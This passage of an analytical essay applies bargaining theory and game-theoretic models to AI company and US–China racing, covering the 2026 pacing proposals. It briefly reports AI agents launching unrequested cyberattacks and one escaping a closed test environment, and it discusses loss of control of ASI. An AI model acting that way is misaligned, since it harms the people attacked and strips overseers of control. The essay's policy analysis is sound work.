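| A 600/400 split that A honours | 600 | 400 |
| Peace now, new terms from year two | at least 800 | at most 200 |

Both know that the 600/400 split would be better for them than war. But once the second year begins, A could expect 0.9 × 900 − 10 = 800 from fighting, so it can insist on at least 800 of the remaining 900. That would leave B with at most 100 from the second year and at most 100 from the first. B therefore fights now, because it expects 390 from war and at most 200 from waiting.

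Fearon explains that the declining side, here B, fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. B doesn't need to think that A is greedy or dishonest, and it doesn't fear an attack in the second year, since A would rather get its 800 peacefully. Telling B that 400 is better than 390 doesn't help, because B already knows this and doubts only that it will get the 400.

A larger prize does not solve the problem either. If the prize were 100,000 a year and war still cost 10, B would expect about 400,000 from fighting and about 190,000 from waiting. More destructive war could solve it. If war cost each side more than 105 in the original example, B would do better to wait, provided A later took only what it could expect from fighting and left B the rest. Drexler's argument similarly depends on how much a failed grab destroys, as well as on how much there is to share.

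A can also change B's choice by paying early. It could give B the whole first year's prize plus 200 from other funds. If B received another 100 later, the totals would be 600 and 400, and A would have made the crucial payment before it had the power to refuse. A could also limit how much stronger it grows. If its later chance of victory stayed below about 0.69, B could get more than 390 by waiting, again on the best terms A would accept. Fearon points out that a rising state can benefit from giving up some of its new strength, because this may save it from attack. He interprets the old European practice of compensating rivals when one state gained territory as an example.

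The same problem can arise when a concession shifts power. In 1939, Stalin wanted small Finnish islands that he seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use them to press for more, and the dispute led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. The problem can also arise within a country. Fearon's *Fighting rather than Bargaining* describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which the poor have power only temporarily. The rich can't commit to sharing wealth later, so the poor may revolt while they can. AI's owners could face similar distrust if they promise to share their wealth later, when they no longer need anyone's cooperation.

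Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tested Fearon's theory on 72 people. Player A proposed how to divide a resource, and player B could accept or choose a costly lottery for all of it. A's chance of winning the lottery rose from 30% in the first period to 70% afterwards. Half the participants played with a 70% chance that each period would lead to another, and half with a 30% chance. Once they had some experience, B players rejected 63% of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51% when it was not. Among offers of at least half, the difference was clearer, at 61% and 45%. The direction of the difference fits the theory, but something else also caused rejections, since B players still rejected about half of first offers when the game was likely to end. They may have done so partly because A offered an average of 63% of the resource in those games, below the 73% that the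 theory predicted.

States may also be unable to promise not to attack if striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose the side that attacks first in the $100 dispute has an 80% chance of winning. A surprise attack is worth $60, so each side would need at least $60 to leave the other alone. No split of $100 can give both sides that much, even though both would prefer $50 each to a war in which they attack simultaneously. Friendly language doesn't remove the incentive to strike first, but defences that make a first strike less effective reduce it. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes war by itself, since Europe's powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914.

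### Goods that seem impossible to divide

Some prizes can't be divided, such as a throne or being the first company to build a particular AI system. But rivals can usually still make a deal by paying the loser, offering something on another issue or taking turns. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who used lotteries to allocate construction contracts between families. He therefore found indivisible goods a less convincing cause of war than bluffing or broken promises.

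Powell (2006) concludes that such disputes are commitment problems. Two states could avoid the damage of a war by holding a lottery with the same odds, but they would need a way to enforce the result, because the loser might fight anyway.

Framing has some effect here, because politics often makes goods seem indivisible. Rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries traded land more easily than their successors did, partly because nationalism later made such trades unpopular at home. Similarly, a government that tells voters it must dominate AI completely may make a reasonable compromise harder to accept. Different language could leave more room for compromise, but the parties would still have to arrange any payments and make them binding.

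### Choosing between deals that both sides prefer

Rivals may agree that they need common rules and still disagree about which rules to adopt. Suppose A and B each receive 50 a year without an agreement. One technical standard would give A 85 and B 65, and another would give A 65 and B 85. Both standards are on the Pareto frontier. Krasner thought such disputes, like those over radio and telecommunications described earlier, were more common between states than failures caused by cheating.

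Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states usually have to bargain over the terms of a deal and then enforce them. Cheating is easier to deter when states can detect it quickly and expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a cheater then loses more future cooperation. But the terms also matter more when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones.

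In the example, a party gives up 1.25 by holding out for a month instead of accepting the less favourable standard. If the agreement would otherwise last one year, winning the argument after that month is worth about 18, so waiting is worthwhile if the other side has more than about a 7% chance of giving way in that time. If the agreement would last ten years, winning is worth about 198, and a chance above 0.6% is enough.

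Fearon's model has the same logic. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, and leaders value each year's benefits 10% less than the previous year's. In the slowest case, they have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year. If the discount rate is 5% instead, his formula gives a 39% chance. He assumes only two possible deals. If states can propose any compromise and know how much delay would hurt each other, standard models predict immediate agreement. Delay can return when states don't know this, because a state can hold out to show that waiting does it little harm.

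Positive-sum framing can remind both sides that either standard is better than none, but this gives neither a reason to be the one who concedes. In Fearon's model, the state that loses less from having no agreement holds out longer and is more likely to get its way. A government that emphasises how much it would gain from a deal may therefore encourage its rival to hold out. A side payment would help more directly. If the parties chose the standard that gives A 85 and B 65 a year, and A paid B 10 a year, each would have 75. A shorter agreement, or alternating between standards, would also reduce what either side could gain by delaying.

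Studies of trade and financial talks often find that states argue mainly about terms and seldom mention a fear of cheating. Fearon warns against concluding that enforcement is unimportant. States that expect an agreement to fail rarely negotiate seriously, so researchers who study serious negotiations mostly see cases where enforcement already looked possible. He also treats worries about relative gains as an enforcement problem if a state fears that its partner will later use those gains against it.

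### Creating gains and claiming them

Negotiators often have to reveal what they want before they can find a good trade, but the negotiation scholars David Lax and James Sebenius pointed out that this openness can be dangerous. Sebenius's *Negotiation Analysis* (1992) describes an "inherent tension" between competitive moves to claim value and cooperative moves to create it.

In the earlier two-issue negotiation, A and B each got 80 by taking the issue they valued more. Suppose B reveals its priorities, but A pretends to care a great deal about issue 2, which is worth only 20 to A and 80 to B. A threatens to walk away unless it gets all of issue 1 and half of issue 2. That deal would give A 90 and B 40, and B may accept it if it would get only 30 without a deal.

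| | B reveals its priorities | B hides them |
|---|---|---|
| **A reveals its priorities** | 80, 80 | 40, 90 |
| **A hides them** | 90, 40 | 50, 50 |

If both negotiators hide their priorities, they end up splitting each issue evenly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by hiding their priorities, whether or not the other does the same. They may know that they could both reach a payoff of 80 and still be afraid to say what they want. *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* presents a model in which experienced negotiators' advantage over novices in competitive tasks is greatest when they know the other side's preferences and the stakes are high.

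Revealing information can both help and hurt a negotiator. The Program on Negotiation gives the example of Jane, who must sell her car before moving overseas. A buyer who knows her deadline can wait for a lower price, but knowing why she is selling may reassure the buyer that nothing is wrong with the car. The program cites advice from Robert Mnookin and his coauthors that negotiators can manage this tension but never fully resolve it.

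A cooperative frame may encourage people to speak openly, which helps if both sides do. If only one side takes the frame seriously, that side becomes easier to exploit. Offering a choice of packages, as described earlier, reveals less at a time and doesn't require trust. A mediator who hears both sides' priorities in private could also suggest the trade without giving either side the other's information.

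### Honest disagreement about what is fair

Rivals with complete information may still refuse a deal because they think it is unfair. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had 42 business students negotiate in pairs as a union and a steel company. Both sides read the same five-page case and exchanged written wage offers. If they hadn't agreed after two rounds, a strike began. Each further round counted as a day of the strike, which became increasingly expensive for both sides.

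Before negotiating, the students privately wrote down the wage they thought a neutral third party would consider fair. The union side's average was $10.61 and the company side's was $10.46. Strikes lasted 7.4 days on average. Each additional 10 cents between a pair's estimates predicted about 1.4 more days on strike, and the gap accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in strike length.

The two sides' estimates of what was fair differed by an average of 15 cents, which was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to the company. By the experiment's cost formulas, a seven-day strike cost the union about $600,000 and the company about $1.4 million. The company would have saved money by conceding the full 15 cents.

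In a second experiment, 90 pairs negotiated teachers' salaries, and everyone could see both sides' payoffs and strike costs. Only four pairs avoided a strike. Among pairs who judged what was fair before negotiating, the correlation between the gap in the two sides' judgments and the length of the strike was 0.50. Among pairs who judged afterwards, it was only 0.07, perhaps because people had adjusted their idea of fairness to the result. The strike can't have influenced the earlier judgments, but the correlation doesn't prove that disagreement about fairness caused the delay, because stubborn people may both claim more as fair and hold out longer.

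Some pairs also received background information that a separate group had judged to be neutral. This information made the teachers' side think a higher salary was fair, and participants remembered more facts that favoured their own side. It didn't directly lengthen strikes, but it made the obvious compromise, the midpoint of $25,000, less common. Only 22% of these pairs settled on it, compared with 43% of the others.

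Positive-sum language does little to resolve these disputes, since both sides can agree that a deal would bring gains and still sincerely disagree about their fair shares. Even asking people to imagine a neutral judge left them biased. *Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation* describes negotiators who insist on "genuinely neutral principles" for dividing benefits, but rivals may disagree about which principle is neutral. In a 1982 experiment that Thompson and Loewenstein describe, pairs of players divided 100 lottery tickets that gave one player a chance at $20 and the other a chance at $5. The player with the larger prize wanted to split the tickets equally, while the other wanted 80 of the tickets, which would make their expected winnings equal. Pairs failed to reach a deal more often when the player with the smaller prize knew about both prizes.

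A standard is more likely to work if the parties choose it before they know whom it will favour, or let an outsider apply it. Expecting arbitration may not be enough to make them settle, because they can overestimate their chances of winning. In a 1983 study by Neale and Bazerman, an arbitrator had to choose one of two final offers, and the two sides' estimates of their chances added up to 136% instead of 100%. A binding decision would at least end the dispute. Thompson and Loewenstein also suggest asking negotiators to argue why a settlement that favours the other side might be fair, although they didn't test this.

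### Bringing rivals to the table

A defender of positive-sum framing can reply that rivals have to start talking before they can build any of these tools. De Dreu (2014), in *Negotiating Deals*, notes that negotiation happens only if both parties choose it over alternatives such as withdrawing or using force. A leader who believes that no agreement could help may not send inspectors, lawyers or economists to discuss one.

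Talk alone can sometimes help with this step. Fearon cites a model by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which a party can credibly signal that it is willing to negotiate seriously just by saying so. Such a signal can work because a party with no interest in a deal may have little to gain from starting talks. Once talks begin, however, the same party would have much to gain from exaggerating its strength, so talk may be useless for reaching a settlement.

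Fearon also expects that when states can't yet monitor or enforce an agreement, they will either discuss how to do so, sign something vague or not bargain at all. Positive-sum framing could make discussions of monitoring and enforcement more likely, which would help even if the early meetings didn't settle how to divide the gains. Governments may also find it easier to defend technical talks on inspection to their voters if they have described the other side as a possible partner.

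But one side may grow stronger while the talks go on. In the ten-year example, if B spends the first year in friendly discussions that leave A free to grow stronger, B ends up with at most 200 instead of the 390 it could have expected from fighting. B has good reason to accept the invitation only if the talks can produce a payment or a limit on A's power before the year is over.

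## Can shared interests slow the race between AI companies?

AI companies compete for customers, but none of them would profit from a disaster that shut down the whole industry. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when this shared interest is enough to make profit-maximising firms slow down without a government forcing them to.

### A race with a shared disaster

The model has two firms. Each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety, which could stand for research on controlling AI or for how well institutions are prepared, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike at any time while the more capable firm is ahead of safety, but not otherwise. It would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms are pacing when both are level with safety and advance at speed *g*.

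A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.1, *g* is 0.5, and a racing firm adds one unit of capability a year. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10% a year, and if both pace, by about 5%. Racing therefore adds 5% a year to growth but brings a yearly risk, λ, of losing everything. If this risk is the same however far the firms are ahead of safety, pacing is at least as good for both when

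λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

If the risk instead rises as the firms get further ahead, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing worth the same amount.

The table below shows the value of each course of action in years of current profits, assuming that firms discount future profits by 20% a year. An equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each firm, where neither firm can gain by changing only its own plan.

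| Yearly risk when ahead of safety | Value to each if both pace | Value to each if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7 | 8.3 | Racing |
| 8% | 6.7 | 5.6 | Racing or pacing |
| 15% | 6.7 | 4.0 | Pacing |

At 2%, the disaster is too unlikely to justify giving up the growth. At 8%, both firms would be better off pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium. If a firm is slightly ahead and knows that its rival will race whatever happens, slowing to the safe speed means giving up (1 − *g*)α, or 10% a year, because its rival doesn't slow down too. Avoiding an 8% risk isn't worth that much. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down alone until its rival catches up ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout, but that is enough to make it race.

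Above 10%, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

When two firms are tied at the safety threshold and can see each other's capabilities, pacing is an equilibrium whenever both prefer it to racing. A firm that breaks away gains almost nothing, because its rival sees this at once and races too. Firms facing an 8% risk can still end up racing, but only because each expects the other to race. Neither would gain by breaking away from pacing later, so this isn't a commitment problem.

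The firms can also wait too long to slow down. If they are already ahead of safety, they have to pause and give up growth while the danger continues. With an 8% risk and the other numbers above, two tied firms will pause if safety can catch up within about 1.6 years. If it would take longer, they do better by racing.

### What expectations can change

Cooperative labels seem to work by helping people coordinate, which in this model could matter only in the middle range, between 5% and 10%. In that range, a message that made each firm expect the other to pace could move both from racing to pacing. Below 5%, a firm is better off racing even if it is sure its rival would pace. Above 10%, a leader has reason to slow down even without reassurance.

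Warning AI companies about a danger could do more to slow the race than describing the future as positive-sum. If two firms think the risk is 2% and learn that it is really 8%, slowing down becomes possible. But this warning is about a shared danger, and a speaker could give it without mentioning shared gains.

Promises of abundance don't encourage restraint in this model. Multiplying all profits by a thousand doesn't change either threshold, because the firms' potential gains and losses from racing grow by the same factor. Drexler's argument relied on extra resources mattering less to those who already have a lot, whereas these firms value every dollar equally. If abundance makes profits rise faster with capability, restraint becomes harder. For example, raising α − β from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the risk at which pacing becomes worthwhile, from 5% to 10%.

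Faster safety research has the opposite effect. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the thresholds fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. At an 8% risk, constant racing then stops being an equilibrium, so firms no longer have to guess what their rivals will do.

Nobody has measured these quantities for real companies, so we can't tell which range the industry is in. The model also has only two firms, while a real agreement would have to hold among several. On the other hand, its firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

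### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so rivals may not know how far a company has got. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between developing a capability and revealing it. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead afterwards.

With the numbers above, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is shorter than about 1.4 years at a 6% risk, or about 5.6 years at an 8% risk. These limits depend on how fast the industry moves. If profits, risk and discounting all ran ten times as fast, the limits would be less than eight weeks and about seven months.

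If the lag is longer than the limit, pacing can fail as an equilibrium even when it is better for both firms. Positive-sum framing can't solve this problem, because a firm that trusts its rival to pace has more to gain by racing in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by giving outside evaluators access. When the risk is above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag. But when capabilities are hidden, joint racing can also be an equilibrium at any level of risk, by a weaker test than the one used for the table, so expectations could matter above 10% too.

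In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached almost the opposite conclusion about secrecy. They modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI, with each team deciding only once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. They found that the danger was greater when the teams knew more about each other's capabilities. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep adjusting their speed, so they can use the same knowledge to respond when a rival speeds up. Transparency is therefore more likely to help if companies have time to react before one of them gets decisively ahead.

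### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better, but might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They also said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development.

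On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, and he feared that a more capable swarm could cause catastrophic damage within a year.

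He proposed three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Their support mattered because, in a coordination problem, each company needs some sign that the others are willing to cooperate. But expressing it required no sacrifice, and even a company that planned to keep racing would have wanted its rivals to slow down.

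Two more specific proposals followed on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies could relax the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI argued that the rules had to be shared so that cautious companies would not fall behind.

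On the same day, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for legislation, including outside evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pacing itself. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

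By December, the leaders of the two companies agreed that unrestrained progress was dangerous, that companies should pass some limits only with adequate safeguards, and that one company's restraint wasn't enough. But they had not agreed on a number for any shared limit. Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that didn't comply.

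### How to measure a limit

OpenAI wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Companies build a model in two main stages. They first pretrain it to predict large amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Perplexity, or the equivalent figure called pretraining loss, measures the first stage.

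Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure in November and published the company's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were more urgent.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he thought pretraining loss had three drawbacks as a limit.

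A limit on pretraining loss misses whatever a model learns in the second stage of training. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports Kaplan's examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Companies could also change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. And a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways their developers didn't intend. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) raises the related concern that companies could use the time they gained to find better training methods.

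Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures reflect the danger more directly, but a single number is easier to compare between companies.

Another approach is to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work counts towards this limit, so that companies can't escape it by relabelling what they do. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but that would discourage it from using spare computing power on safety. Westover and Sheffield would therefore exempt some safety and product work, and count doubtful cases as capabilities work. But companies are learning to get more out of the same computing power,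 which this limit wouldn't account for.

Disputes about measurement can be honest scientific disagreements and still affect which company gains an advantage. A limit on pretraining would hurt a company that relies on ever larger pretraining runs more than one that relies more on reinforcement learning. The choice of measure is therefore a distributive conflict, like the choice between two technical standards when both sides prefer either one to having none.

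### Who has to slow down

The same problem arises over the form of the limit. Suppose one company's capability is 100 and another's is 80. A ceiling of 110 stops the leader first and lets its rival catch up. An annual limit of 10 points on each company's gains keeps them 20 apart if both advance as fast as allowed. Both rules slow the frontier, but the leader has reason to prefer the annual limit, and its rival the ceiling.

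In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down and lets its rival catch up, and the two then advance together. Amodei, by contrast, wrote that a coordinated strategy would let companies do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. Both could be true of the industry as a whole if every company slowed down equally, but a company hoping to overtake the leader would then gain less from the arrangement.

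People also disagree about how much restraint is enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström ridicules the 14-day wait, comparing it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. According to Parekh, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The coordination problem would lead us to expect this gap, since Anthropic is offering a shorter wait on its own than it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. The gap would also suit a company that wanted credit for restraint without slowing down much.

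Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement to slow down. He thinks that making AI safe would take many years of slower progress, and that American companies couldn't slow progress for that long by themselves. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Both want to avoid disaster, but they disagree about how close it is, and describing their common interests can't settle that disagreement.

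### Who profits from restraint

Critics suspect that established companies want rules that protect them from competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposals for mandatory testing would bring new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who otherwise have little in common.

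Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it shapes rules for its own benefit. One reply is that limits on the most advanced models mainly restrict the companies that build them. The objection is stronger against some proposals than others. A ceiling would leave newcomers room to catch up, but a limit on everyone's rate of progress would leave them much less, and rich companies could more easily afford expensive testing. A rule may also be necessary even if a company profits from it. In the model, firms agree to pace themselves because it is profitable.

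On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani reports that they want to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that the slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence includes the public statements of 12 September and the employees' statement from July.

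According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to competitors privately agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. This complicates positive-sum framing, because a chief executive who publicly tells rivals that they would all gain from slowing down is also providing evidence for such a lawsuit.

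In the model, pacing differs from an ordinary price-fixing cartel, where companies gain because customers pay more. Firms that pace earn less each year than they would by racing, as long as no disaster happens. With an 8% risk, pacing makes each firm about 20% more valuable, entirely because it is more likely to survive. Customers would get improvements more slowly but would also be more likely to avoid the disaster. However, Fudenberg and Koh leave out the cost of developing AI. Real companies could save a lot of money by training fewer large models, and they might not pass the savings on. Pacing could therefore be a Pareto improvement for the companies but leave some of their customers worse off.

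Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. Permission to talk might be enough for companies that want to share safety methods, but it would probably give less protection to companies that agreed to delay their products, which is the most important kind of coordination for pacing. OpenAI's November proposal says that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, so even supporters of shared limits have reason to want a public body to set them.

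### What would show that words changed conduct

Companies have acted as well as talked since July. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and announced its two delays. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But it did so after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, so the incident explains the pause better than anyone's positive-sum language does.

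The exchange of figures is better evidence. Pachocki linked to Amodei's essay when he explained why OpenAI was publishing its data, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". Each company gave a rival useful information, and Anthropic did so because OpenAI had. Sharing figures also reduces the secrecy that makes restraint hard to sustain, though charts of past progress reveal less than an evaluator inside the company could.

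We would need to know a company's original plans to show that shared-interest language slowed it down. Training schedules from before and after 12 September would help, especially those of companies whose leaders endorsed Amodei's essay. A costly delay would count as evidence if no accident, technical problem or new law explained it. Anthropic's six-week delay may qualify, but the company could have had other reasons for it. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the measures, so investors apparently didn't expect them to cost much.

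Records of what executives expected would be even more useful. If positive-sum language works by helping companies coordinate, executives should have become more confident that their rivals would slow down, and changed their own plans as a result. Embedded evaluators might see such records, and the antitrust lawsuit could bring some of the records into court.

Companies may also copy each other's safety practices because doing so helps them recruit. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, competition for staff would give companies a reason to copy them even if nobody had described AI as positive-sum.

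Finally, the appeals mix shared gains with shared danger. Amodei begins both essays with the diseases that AI could cure, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this good future instead of arguing for it. Amodei's stated reasons for slowing down are the speed of recursive self-improvement and the attack by OpenAI's agents. If his essay persuaded a rival to slow down, his warnings are a more likely reason than the benefits he describes.

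## Does the language of mutual benefit ease rivalry between states over AI?

Governments also mix talk of shared gains with talk of shared danger. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two countries should make AI serve "the common well-being of the international community", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November, Scott Bessent said the new AI dialogue with China would help the two governments guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Shared risks give both governments a reason for restraint, but the prospect of shared gains may not, because a government that expects AI to make everyone rich may still want to build it first.

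### A race that both sides would rather avoid

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States must race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument assumes that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons, and that states understand this and act mainly to survive. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but they argue that anyone who accepts them should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous.

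A rival that expects ASI to make its nuclear deterrent useless has reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. If the rival can steal the research instead, it has less reason to attack, but the leader loses much of its lead. The developers could also lose control of the system. ASI would be decisive only if its capabilities jumped too quickly for others to catch up, and such a jump would leave little time to work out how to control it. The few people in charge of ASI could also overpower every other institution in their own country, so an American victory might destroy American democracy instead of protecting it.

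Katzke and Futerman therefore model the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. The table uses their payoffs but reverses the order so that A's come first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, A should race only if it expects B to race. If A puts the chance that B will hold back at *p*, then holding back is worth 10*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). A should hold back if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could make restraint possible.

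This conclusion depends heavily on A's payoff being 0 if it holds back alone. But the analysis also assumes that a state considers being at a rival's mercy as bad as human extinction. If that payoff is −50 instead, A should hold back only if it is more than 86% sure that B will too, and inspections would have to be good enough to make it that sure.

They also give an example in which a government races despite knowing the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that building ASI will end in disaster. If it doesn't build ASI, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as the disaster, so it builds. Further warnings about disaster will not change this decision unless they raise the 10% estimate above 20%, but inspections that cut the chance of China building ASI to below 10% would.

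The table also shows when a promise of prosperity could matter. Suppose both governments come to believe that AI will make each of them 10 points better off in all four outcomes. The differences between the outcomes stay the same, so A still needs to be 11% sure that B will hold back. If they expect the extra 10 points only when both hold back, the figure falls to about 5%. A warning that a race by either side would leave both 10 points worse off has the same effect. A message helps if it makes mutual restraint look better than the alternatives, and warnings about a race do this more directly than general promises about AI.

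But warning that ASI could destroy the world can backfire, because a government may conclude that a rival could use something that powerful against it. Holding back alone then looks worse, so the government needs more confidence than before that its rival will hold back too.

Katzke and Futerman think a public promise to cooperate is a fairly weak commitment, because a state that breaks it mainly loses credibility. They have more confidence in verification, which lets each side see whether the other is complying. But inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see military secrets, a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified as the main obstacle to arms control.

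For this reason, Katzke and Futerman expect that a treaty on AI in general would fail, since its military and civilian uses look alike. They are more hopeful about a treaty on ASI alone, because an ASI project would need enormous data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. They concede that such a project would be harder to detect if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. If companies approach ASI by building ever better products, inspectors will also have to distinguish a forbidden project from the next model a company plans to sell.

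### How bad would a disaster have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when two self-interested states would pause. In the model, each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its ASI, which is ruinous for both. A state that pauses is slower but avoids this risk. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, and a loss of control is worth −*C*. If *W* is 1, the winner takes everything. If *C* is 2, a disaster is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

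Another quantity, σ, measures uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI, and therefore about who will win. Let *B* be 0.15/σ. For two evenly matched states, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))/0.3 − 1

and the best reply to a rival that races when

*C* ≥ 0.85*W*(e^*B* − 1)/0.3 − 1.

| Evenly matched states | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause, even without trust, if *C* is above |
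|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets 30% as much as the winner (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

When *C* is between the two figures, the states are in a trust dilemma, where joint racing and a joint pause are both stable. Warnings about losing control raise *C*, which can move the states into this range or beyond it.

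Talk of mutual benefit can ease rivalry or worsen it. If a state believes it would share in the gains even if its rival won, *W* is lower. When *C* is 1, for instance, a joint pause is unstable if the winner takes all but stable if the loser gets 30% as much as the winner. But if a state hears only that victory will bring enormous wealth, a safe victory looks more valuable, which lowers *C* because *C* is measured relative to that value. If the prize doubled while the disaster stayed equally bad, a *C* of 2 would fall to 1, and racing would be the only stable outcome in the winner-takes-all case.

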